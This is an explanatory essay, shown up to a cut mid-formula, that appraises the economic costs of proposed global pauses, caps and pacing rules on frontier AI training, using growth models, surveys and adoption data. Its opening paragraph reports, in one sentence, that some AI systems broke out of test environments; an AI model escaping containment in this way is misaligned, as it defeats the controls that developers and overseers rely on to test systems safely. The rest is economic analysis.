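# Economic costs and forgone benefits of global limits on frontier AI

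## What a global limit would restrict, and which losses count as costs

A global limit on frontier AI is an international rule that restricts how companies and governments may build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals for such limits multiplied in 2026, as AI systems began to do part of the work of building their successors and some broke out of test environments. A limit has costs. It delays economic growth and medical progress, and it prevents some data centers from being used as their owners planned. Its intended benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Weighing the costs against the benefit requires knowing what the rule forbids and which of the resulting losses are losses to society as a whole.

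### Training, inference and compute

"Frontier" is a relative term, and the models it covers change every few months. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable. A developer trains such a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and, in later rounds, does useful work. Training can occupy many thousands of specialized chips for months. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the developer runs the finished model for users, a process called inference. "Compute" means the chips, data centers and electricity used for training and inference, and also the amount of calculation performed, measured in operations.

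Developers can also adapt a finished model to a purpose such as reading medical records by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short extra round of training that uses a small fraction of the original compute. They can improve a product without changing the model's weights by writing a better harness, the software that lets the model search files, run programs and check its own work.

Most proposed limits restrict training, while users benefit from AI through inference. So even a strict limit on new models would leave a lot of AI in use and still improving.

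### Cap, pause and pacing

A cap can limit either the compute used in each training run or the capability of the resulting models, and it leaves developers free below that limit. Engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so models under a fixed compute cap continue to improve, but more slowly. A capability cap blocks improvement past a set level however efficient training becomes, so more benefits are lost for each year that it binds.

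A pause stops the training of new frontier models until a set date or until some condition holds. The best-known request for one is the 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts.

Pacing slows development without stopping it. Developers might have to wait between one model and the next, or satisfy outside evaluators before going on.

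As usually worded, all of these limits let companies keep serving their existing models and improving the harnesses. Banks and hospitals could keep reorganizing their work around existing AI. Narrow scientific models, such as those that predict protein shapes, normally need far less compute than general-purpose models and would stay below most ceilings. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because it is a form of training and enough of it can make a model more capable. Drafters therefore have to specify how much to permit.

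### The proposals of 2026

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to do AI research. According to the statement, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world lacks those tools. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes. Meeting their request would cost little beyond developing the tools, and the large costs would begin only if governments then used them.

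Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. He also wrote in the essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If both beliefs are right, the extra time would delay cures, and some people would die as a result.

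Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people in most fields. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which the House bill defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. This would cost much more than a pause that allowed fine-tuning. The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so its length is unknown. The bill is national, but Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it also calls for international agreements. It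 has not become law, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress convenes in January.

The most restrictive proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes this as a treaty of unlimited duration, though he says the two seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A ban that extends to infrastructure could restrict inference as well as training, in which case the loss would include services people already use.

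Two newer proposals came from inside the industry in November. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him, according to the news report *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would cap capability, which Pachocki would measure partly by perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

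In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, published the same day, David Manheim (2026) pointed out that the score depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and the minus-logarithms add up to 800 for each (the numbers are invented). A model that cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that cuts it into 1,200 scores 0.67 and would already be past a ceiling of 0.68. A detail of measurement can therefore determine which company bears the cost of a cap. Dividing by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens would remove this distortion.

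Amodei made his second proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that would slow it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the elements: risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and a waiting period. During that period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. As worded, the waiting period restricts only that use, so customers could have the model in the meantime. The cost would come later, because the models after it would arrive more slowly. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO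 Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks.

The length of a restriction is a poor guide to the delay it causes. Eli Lifland, whose group models the pace of AI research and would prefer an outright pause, projects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He also projects that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but cost estimates should still be based on how long the benefits are delayed rather than on the number of days written into the rule.

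In a September 1 forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie Guthmann (2026) asked what such a delay costs per year and said he had not seen great analysis of it. This is only one person's impression, but his scenario makes the question concrete. In it, the weights of today's best models become public and frontier training then stops. A team may still spend, say, a hundredth of the original training compute each year on fine-tuning, and everyone may still improve harnesses, run data centers more efficiently and invent new ways of organizing a company around the models. The question is then how much lower economic growth would be over one year, five years or longer, and how much slower capabilities would grow. Because models and their uses would keep improving under the limit, a good estimate of the cost has to compare two worlds that are both changing.

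### Which losses count

The cost of a global limit is the difference between the world with the limit and the baseline, which is the world without it. Delays that would happen anyway are not costs of the limit, so a baseline in which AI development runs at full speed would overstate the cost. Developers have already begun to slow themselves, as with Anthropic's six-week delay, and governments have also intervened. Fortune reports that export controls took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks in 2026.

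In arguing against a long delay, Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and that a world without superintelligence also faces dangers from other technologies. But the baseline, the world without a limit, includes AI's own risks. A growth forecast that assumes all goes well will therefore overstate the benefits lost to a limit, unless the appraiser accounts for the chance of catastrophe elsewhere in the calculation.

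A temporary limit only delays much of the benefit it blocks. An employee whose raise of $100 a month starts three months late loses $300 but still gets the raise. Similarly, suppose new models would add 100 to world income in their first year, 200 in their second, and 300 in every year after that. With a year's delay, the additions are 0, 100, 200 and then 300. The loss is 100 in each of the first three years, for a total of 300, which equals one year of the benefit at its full level. If the benefit never levels off, the losses continue every year, and their total depends on how heavily one discounts the future.

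Some losses are permanent even when the delay is short. If a cure arrives a year late, later patients still benefit, but a patient who dies during that year never receives it. A permanent ban forgoes all the benefits, so an estimate of its losses is little help in estimating those from a one-year delay.

Money that nobody can get back is a sunk cost, and it should not influence the decision. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion to build. Over its remaining life, it would earn $12 billion after running costs if its owner could train new models there, and $9 billion if the owner could only run existing ones. The limit then costs $3 billion. The $10 billion is left out because it is already spent with or without the limit. Money set aside for a data center that is only planned is not yet sunk, because its backers can still spend it on something else.

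A transfer is a gain to one party that is a loss to another. If a baker has to stay away from the Saturday market and her customers buy their bread at the next stall, that stall gains most of the profit she loses. The town loses only what the other stall can't replace, such as her better bread. Similarly, a frontier developer might lose contracts to a company that sells a cheaper, older model. Whether the lost profit counts as a cost depends on whose gains and losses the appraisal includes. Profit that moves from an American company to a French one is a loss in an appraisal for the United States but cancels out in an appraisal for the world.

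Double counting means entering one loss twice under different names. If the owner of an apartment may not rent it out for three years, the owner loses the rent, and the apartment's price falls because a buyer would not receive that rent either. If the rent is $10,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 5 percent, the price falls by about $27,000. That is the value of the lost rent in today's money, so adding the fall in price to the lost rent would roughly double the true loss.

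The valuations of AI companies depend on expectations of continued breakthroughs (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*), so a binding limit could push share prices down sharply. That fall would be investors' estimate of the future income the companies would lose. A cost estimate can therefore include either the fall in value or the lost income, but adding them together would count the same loss twice. Neither figure measures the loss to society, because some of the income would have come at competitors' expense, and shareholders never receive the benefit that users get beyond what they pay.

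### The steps of an appraisal

With these definitions an appraiser can work through a proposed limit in order:

1. Define the limit. Write down what it forbids and what it leaves open, fine-tuning included, which countries it binds, and when and how it ends.
2. Fix the baseline for growth, health and risk, with the slowdowns that would happen anyway.
3. Estimate the losses in growth, in health and in the value of capital. Each is a gap from the baseline, after allowing for what existing models still deliver, and lost income should appear only once.
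4. Allocate the losses to firms and countries. Transfers drop out of the world total at this point, but they remain important for predicting who will resist the limit or ask for compensation.
5. Estimate how far the limit lowers the probability of catastrophe. The answer need not be positive: Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.
6. Value both sides in the same unit, usually money or years of life. This takes a figure for the value of a life and a rate for discounting the future.
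7. Compare them, and find out which assumptions would reverse the result.

The order of the steps matters because mistakes in early steps carry into later ones. If an appraiser takes "pause" to mean that hospitals must switch off the models they already use, the estimate of health losses in the third step will be far too high, and choosing discount rates carefully in the sixth step won't correct it.

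## Estimating the economic growth lost to a delay

A growth forecast estimates how much AI would add to output over time, and a limit delays those gains. The cost of the delay depends on how fast AI's contribution is rising when the limit takes effect, so two forecasts with the same total gain can imply very different costs for a one-year delay.

### From a forecast to a cost

Suppose output grows at a yearly rate g₀ until AI takes hold and at a faster rate g₁ afterwards, and a limit postpones the switch by D years. During those D years the economy grows at g₀ when it would have grown at g₁. Output that grows continuously at a rate g multiplies by exp(gD) over D years. By the end of the delay the limited economy has therefore multiplied by exp(g₀D), while the unlimited one would have multiplied by exp(g₁D). From then on both grow at g₁, so the ratio between them stays the same. Output remains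 lower by

1 − exp(−(g₁ − g₀)D).

If AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, a one-year delay would reduce output in every later year by 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1 percent. If AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, the loss would be about 8 percent. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so these losses would start at or slightly above $1 trillion and $8 trillion a year, respectively, and grow with the economy.

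The economy keeps growing at 2 percent during the delay, so it falls less than a full year behind in both cases. It reaches any given level of output about four months late in the slower case and about ten months late in the faster one.

The losses from a delay continue indefinitely only if AI raises growth permanently. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for five years, and growth then returns to normal. As with any benefit that levels off, a year's delay then costs one year of the full gain, here 5 percent of a year's output. If AI raised growth by one point permanently, the losses would add up to about 20 percent of a year's output after 20 years and keep accumulating. Growth is the same in both cases for the first five years, so early growth figures can't show which one applies.

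More generally, in both cases the loss at any date is the amount by which AI's contribution to output would have risen over the previous D years without the delay.

### Forecasts built from tasks

The best-known low forecast, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a technology raises productivity by roughly the share of the economy it affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. For example, if AI affects a twentieth of all costs and cuts them by a fifth, productivity rises by 1 percent.

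*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs. AI can affect about 20 percent of tasks, labor makes up 57 percent of the relevant costs, and AI saves 27 percent of that labor. Their product is about 3 percent. Acemoglu then lowers this figure a lot to account for how much of the work firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher after a decade, with productivity rising by about 0.05 percent a year.

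*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts this into extra growth of about 0.12 percent a year, so a year's delay would cost about a tenth of a percent of output. The same paper uses a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7 percent over ten years, which implies a loss of 0.7 percent for a one-year delay. It also includes a scenario in which growth rises from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year, which implies a loss of 15 percent. The losses that published forecasts imply for the same delay thus differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

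*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu leaves out AI's effect on research. Its author thinks that even a mild change, such as research that relies more on computing, could double productivity growth. This is a fair objection to a ten-year forecast, but it matters less for the next few years if research moves slowly, as it does in a newer model.

That model comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute. The economists state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. In their model of the US economy, AI's productivity gain depends on the product of the share of tasks that AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. They choose low, middle and high values for 2030 and compare the resulting economy with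 one that has no AI and grows at 2 percent a year. The last column below applies the delay rule to their growth rates.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP above no-AI path | GDP growth per year | GDP lost in 2030 if AI's gains come a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
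| Extreme | 30% | about 120% | 32.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a limit that began that year would seem to cost little at first, whichever scenario turned out to be right, and most of the cost would appear later.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but an appraiser needs them to calculate an expected loss. With invented probabilities of 60 percent for the modest scenario, 30 percent for the substantial one and 10 percent for the extreme one, the expected loss is about 2.5 percent of 2030 output, and half of it comes from the extreme scenario. An estimate based only on the modest scenario, the most likely of the three, would be a sixth as large.

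The GDP figures also overstate what people would lose. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI, while measured productivity is only 13 percent higher. Much of the additional GDP therefore comes from additional equipment, which has to be paid for by consuming less or borrowing. A delay postpones this expense along with the output.

Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. The model includes no advances in robotics, and AI's help with research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks such as running experiments hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this productivity gain a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

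### Growth of 10 percent a year or more

Some economists and AI researchers think AI could raise growth well past 10 percent a year. They argue that human labor limits growth because investment ordinarily adds machines but not workers, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the workers' tasks, investment can add both machines and labor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 of chips, power plants and other equipment produces $60 of output in a year, half of which is reinvested, while $10 of equipment wears out. The stock of equipment then grows by $20, or 20 percent, and output grows with it. The same growth repeats the next year as long as AI can do every task that production needs.

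*GATE* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, builds this reasoning into a model of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for more chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Developers use part of the resulting compute to train AI models, and more training compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs the AI models as "digital workers" alongside people. Their output raises income, some of which pays for still more compute. During automation, annual growth in the simulations reaches 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent.

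*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, the paper's threshold for "explosive", requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Skeptics reply that tasks depend on each other. An architect who can draw plans in a minute doesn't get the house built sooner if the bricklayers are busy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that remain slow take up a growing share of production costs as other tasks become cheap.

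The size of the effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. Suppose labor is the only other input, AI does a share s of all tasks for free, and the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. At that elasticity, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². If s is 30 percent, output roughly doubles, and making AI better at those tasks cannot raise it further.

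This ceiling is on the level of output, so it doesn't rule out very fast growth for a while. Doubling output over 30 years adds a little over 2 percentage points to yearly growth, but doubling it within four years adds almost 18. Both sides could therefore be partly right. If there is a ceiling, the loss from a delay ends when the delayed economy reaches it.

GATE already includes this dependence between tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added more obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who can't move to other tasks. Even with all of these, growth reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. A one-year delay that held growth to an ordinary 3 percent instead would cost nearly 9 percent of output.

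There are good reasons not to put GATE's numbers straight into an appraisal. Its default settings give growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They also give an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners committed to the Stargate data centers. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little, but it could just as well mean that the model leaves out large obstacles. Epoch AI concedes that GATE lets software replace manual workers without the robots it would need. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists other obstacles the model omits, including shortages of training data and rules that reserve certain jobs for people. It also notes that AI in the model doesn't speed up research outside chips and algorithms, an omission that lowers the growth estimates.

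*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews this literature and attributes the range of forecasts to different assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how much tasks depend on one another and how fast firms adopt AI. GATE makes growth above 10 percent hard to dismiss once AI can do a third of all work, but it is a poor guide to when that would happen.

### What economists expect

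*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 (described in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in each group was 2.5 percent yearly GDP growth. Standard forecasts for the US are 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. If AI accounts for the whole difference, a year's delay costs 0.5 to 0.8 percent of output.

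The economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent probability to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Relative to long-run growth of 1.7 percent, a year's delay would then reduce output by a little under 2 percent. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives 12.5 percent, although it leaves out robots. The economists may be right that bottlenecks would hold growth down, or they may be relying too heavily on a past that contained no such technology.

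People's forecasts also depend on what they are asked. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with 2030 GDP about 8 percent above the path without AI. When the earlier survey asked the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer implied a much smaller effect.

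### Does the growth come from frontier training?

A limit on training stops better models from arriving, but firms keep adopting existing ones. The calculation so far has ignored this distinction and treated all AI progress as delayed.

The model of Korinek and colleagues can be used to separate the gain from wider use of AI from the gain from more capable AI. Suppose the range of tasks that AI affects and its usefulness on each task stay at their mid-2026 values until 2030, while use spreads as each scenario assumes. By a rough calculation from the paper's inputs, about 70 percent of the productivity gain in 2030 would remain in the modest scenario, 36 percent in the substantial one and 16 percent in the extreme one. These shares are probably too low, because the starting value for the range of tasks counts only those for which people already use AI, and existing models could do others.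 Still, a long freeze would forgo the largest share of the gain in the extreme scenario, where the gain is also largest.

Merali tested the link between training and productivity more directly. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none, on professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. People finished about 8 percent faster for each year newer their model was. Merali attributes 56 percent of this improvement to greater training compute and the rest to better algorithms and similar advances. The estimate for compute is imprecise, though. An effect that large would turn up by chance about three times in ten even if compute made no difference.

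If AI affects 20 percent of tasks and labor is 57 percent of their cost, putting the 8 percent into Acemoglu's formula implies that losing a year of model progress lowers output by about 0.9 percent. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that people use AI for all of those tasks and switch to each new model immediately. But it leaves out any new tasks that better models could take on and any effect on research.

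Merali extrapolates the trend and estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade. He replaces Acemoglu's cost saving of 27 percent with a productivity gain of 175 percent and assumes that all of the affected work is profitable to automate. His estimate looks too high, because the formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64 percent less time for each task, and with a saving of 64 percent the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent. About 5 percentage points of that would come from the models Merali tested, and only about 2 from later progress.

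In his results on quality, however, the strongest models working alone earned average grades above 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong, so those with the best models were making good drafts worse. As long as people edit AI's work this way, they would lose speed to a pause in training but little quality. The loss would be greater once firms let models finish the work alone. We can't tell from the experiment how much greater, since its tasks were short and its models had few of the tools that AI agents use.

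How much progress a limit stops also depends on its wording. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A cap on initial training alone would not stop this progress, but a pause that also banned fine-tuning would stop much of it. Bengio and colleagues also think progress could slow by 2030 for lack of data or energy, in which case the limit would delay less progress.

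### Catching up after a pause

The delay rule also assumes that developers resume exactly where they stopped. But chip makers would keep improving and selling chips during most kinds of pause, and researchers could develop better algorithms on small models. When the pause ended, developers could train a much better model than the one they had postponed.

A simple way to include this is to let c be the fraction of the delay that developers make up soon after the limit ends. The effective delay is then (1 − c)D, and the lasting loss becomes

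1 − exp(−(g₁ − g₀)(1 − c)D).

If growth would have risen from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year pause would cause a lasting loss of about 8 percent of output. The loss would be about 4 percent if developers later made up half of the lost time.

If the economy fully catches up after the pause, there is no lasting loss, but it still loses output in the meantime. If the shortfall grows steadily to 8 percent during the pause year and then closes steadily over three years, the total loss is 16 percent of one year's output. Without catch-up, the economy would lose more than that within three years of the end of the pause, and the losses would continue.

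There is very little evidence on the value of c. Lifland's projection for a six-week delay in pretraining implies that developers would make up more than 90 percent of the lost time. In his projection for Amodei's proposed waiting period, however, the delay in automating white-collar work is longer than the wait, which would make c negative, because the rule would apply again to each significantly better model. Both projections come from one forecasting model and concern what AI can do. Economic output would respond later, as firms put the new AI models to use.

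Catch-up would be smaller after a long pause, or one with no clear end. Investors who doubt that developers will be allowed to train new models have less reason to pay for chips. In GATE, the cost of expanding the stock of compute rises disproportionately with the speed of expansion, so developers couldn't cheaply replace all the missing chips in the year after a pause. Research on small models may also miss methods whose benefits appear only at full scale. But firms that had spent the pause reorganizing around existing AI could put a new model to work faster.

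Some catching up would also happen outside the AI industry. In both GATE and the model of Korinek and colleagues, discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate. An economy that has fallen behind in research therefore has easier discoveries ahead of it and slowly catches up. With the values that Korinek and colleagues use for research in general, closing half the gap would take very roughly 15 to 20 years.

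## Estimating what existing AI would still deliver during a halt

AI adds *a* × *V* to output, where *V* is the gain in output if firms used the available AI everywhere it is worth using, and *a* is the share of that full use they have reached so far. During a halt on training, existing models would still deliver more as *a* kept rising, while *V* would stay roughly constant. Without the halt, new models would also raise *V* and might make *a* rise faster.

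Without a new frontier model, firms can still gain from wider adoption, reorganized work, better harnesses and any fine-tuning the rule allows. As better chips and software make existing models cheaper to run, firms can also afford uses that were too expensive before.

A task requires a new model if existing models fail at it regardless of their tools, or make too many mistakes to work unchecked. The boundary between these tasks and the ones existing models can handle is blurry, because a harness that tests a model's work can sometimes make it reliable enough without new training.

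### How far existing AI has spread

The best measure of AI adoption in the United States comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The sample rotates through a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. That month 17.3 percent said yes. The share rose to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, and the share was 25.0 percent on November 1.

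*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put AI use at 18 percent of American firms around the end of 2025, but at 32 percent when it weighted firms by their number of employees, because large firms use AI more. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

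None of these figures measures how much of its work a firm does with AI. A plumber who drafted one email with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs its whole call center on AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business program in August 2026 and found that 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026)). The true value of a is therefore probably lower than the share of firms that use AI, which leaves more room for growth during a halt.

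Firms' plans help predict AI use in the first few months of a halt. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. But those businesses made their plans while better models kept arriving.

### From use to output

Wider use of AI does not always raise output. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI, and 80 percent of those who used it in their own jobs said it made them more productive. But only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025, even though more organizations were using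 AI on a large scale.

These are respondents' opinions rather than figures from financial accounts. The 37 percent is a share of organizations, so it could stay flat while the gain at each organization grew. Earnings also exclude benefits that competition passes on to customers. If every accounting firm in a town uses AI to halve the time a tax return takes, the firms may charge less and earn the same. Flat earnings are therefore weak evidence that society gains little.

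Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output more directly. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised commits (saved batches of changes to a program) by about 40 percent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But releases, meaning finished versions of software, rose by only 30 percent. New apps became more common in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise.

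Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human work. The gap between 180 and 30 percent is only a rough guide to how much firms might gain by reorganizing around the models they already have. Closing part of the gap may require models whose code needs less checking, and some of the extra code may be for apps that nobody wants. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

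*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company's attempt to reorganize. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In records on 802 developers, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The paper attributes a rise of 46 percent to AI, based on comparing each developer before and after adoption and adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Two other statistical methods gave only about 14 to 18 percent, and one of those results could easily be due to chance.

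Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by letting AI do the reviewing, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues did not measure what the added code was worth, and they chose a company with unusually good conditions, including no limit on spending for AI tools. That spending rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. The price of inference may matter more at less generous companies. About 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

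### Do the gains grow while the model stays the same?

An appraiser needs to know whether people get more out of an unchanged model over time. Data from He and colleagues can't distinguish the effect of practice from that of better models. Compared with its level before they adopted AI, developers' output was 1.5 times as high after three months and twice as high after nine, but better models arrived during those months. When He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by adding a made-up model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to raise output as much as the real releases did.

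Demirer and colleagues had something closer to a natural experiment, because GitHub's autocomplete tool, Copilot, ran on the same model throughout the second half of 2022. As users gained practice, the increase in their commits fell from 61 percent in the first ten weeks, when they were still experimenting, to 40 percent in the next ten and 36 percent in the ten after that. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in 2025 fell and then leveled off under two successive models, but jumped when Anthropic released a better one, Claude Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues conclude that growth in the gains came mainly from better models.

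This is the best available evidence on a freeze, and it suggests that individuals soon learn all they can about a simple tool. But it covers only 30 weeks, and autocomplete offers little scope for reorganizing work. The same results also give a crude estimate for a longer halt. If nothing after autocomplete had arrived, these developers would have kept about a fifth of the eventual gain in commits and a third of the gain in releases. The true shares could be higher, because engineers might have built some kind of agent around the models of 2022.

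Companies take much longer to reorganize than a programmer takes to learn a tool. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. By then many owners had replaced the one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts with a motor on each machine, so they could arrange the machines to suit the work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Research shows that the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s paid off only where firms also changed their workflows, trained people in new skills and let more employees make decisions.

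These histories make it plausible that existing AI would keep producing benefits for many years. But both technologies also improved greatly over the same period. A firm that reorganized around computers in 1995 used much better machines than those of 1975, so we can't infer from these histories what the older machines would eventually have delivered.

Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds, and that the large economic effects will take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. If adoption does take decades, most firms will be far behind the best models anyway and will lose little in the near term from two years without new ones. If firms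 put new models to use within months, they will start to lose benefits almost as soon as a halt begins.

### A two-year halt with numbers

Suppose firms close a fixed share k of the remaining gap to full use each year. After t years, use has reached

1 − (1 − a₀)(1 − k)^t,

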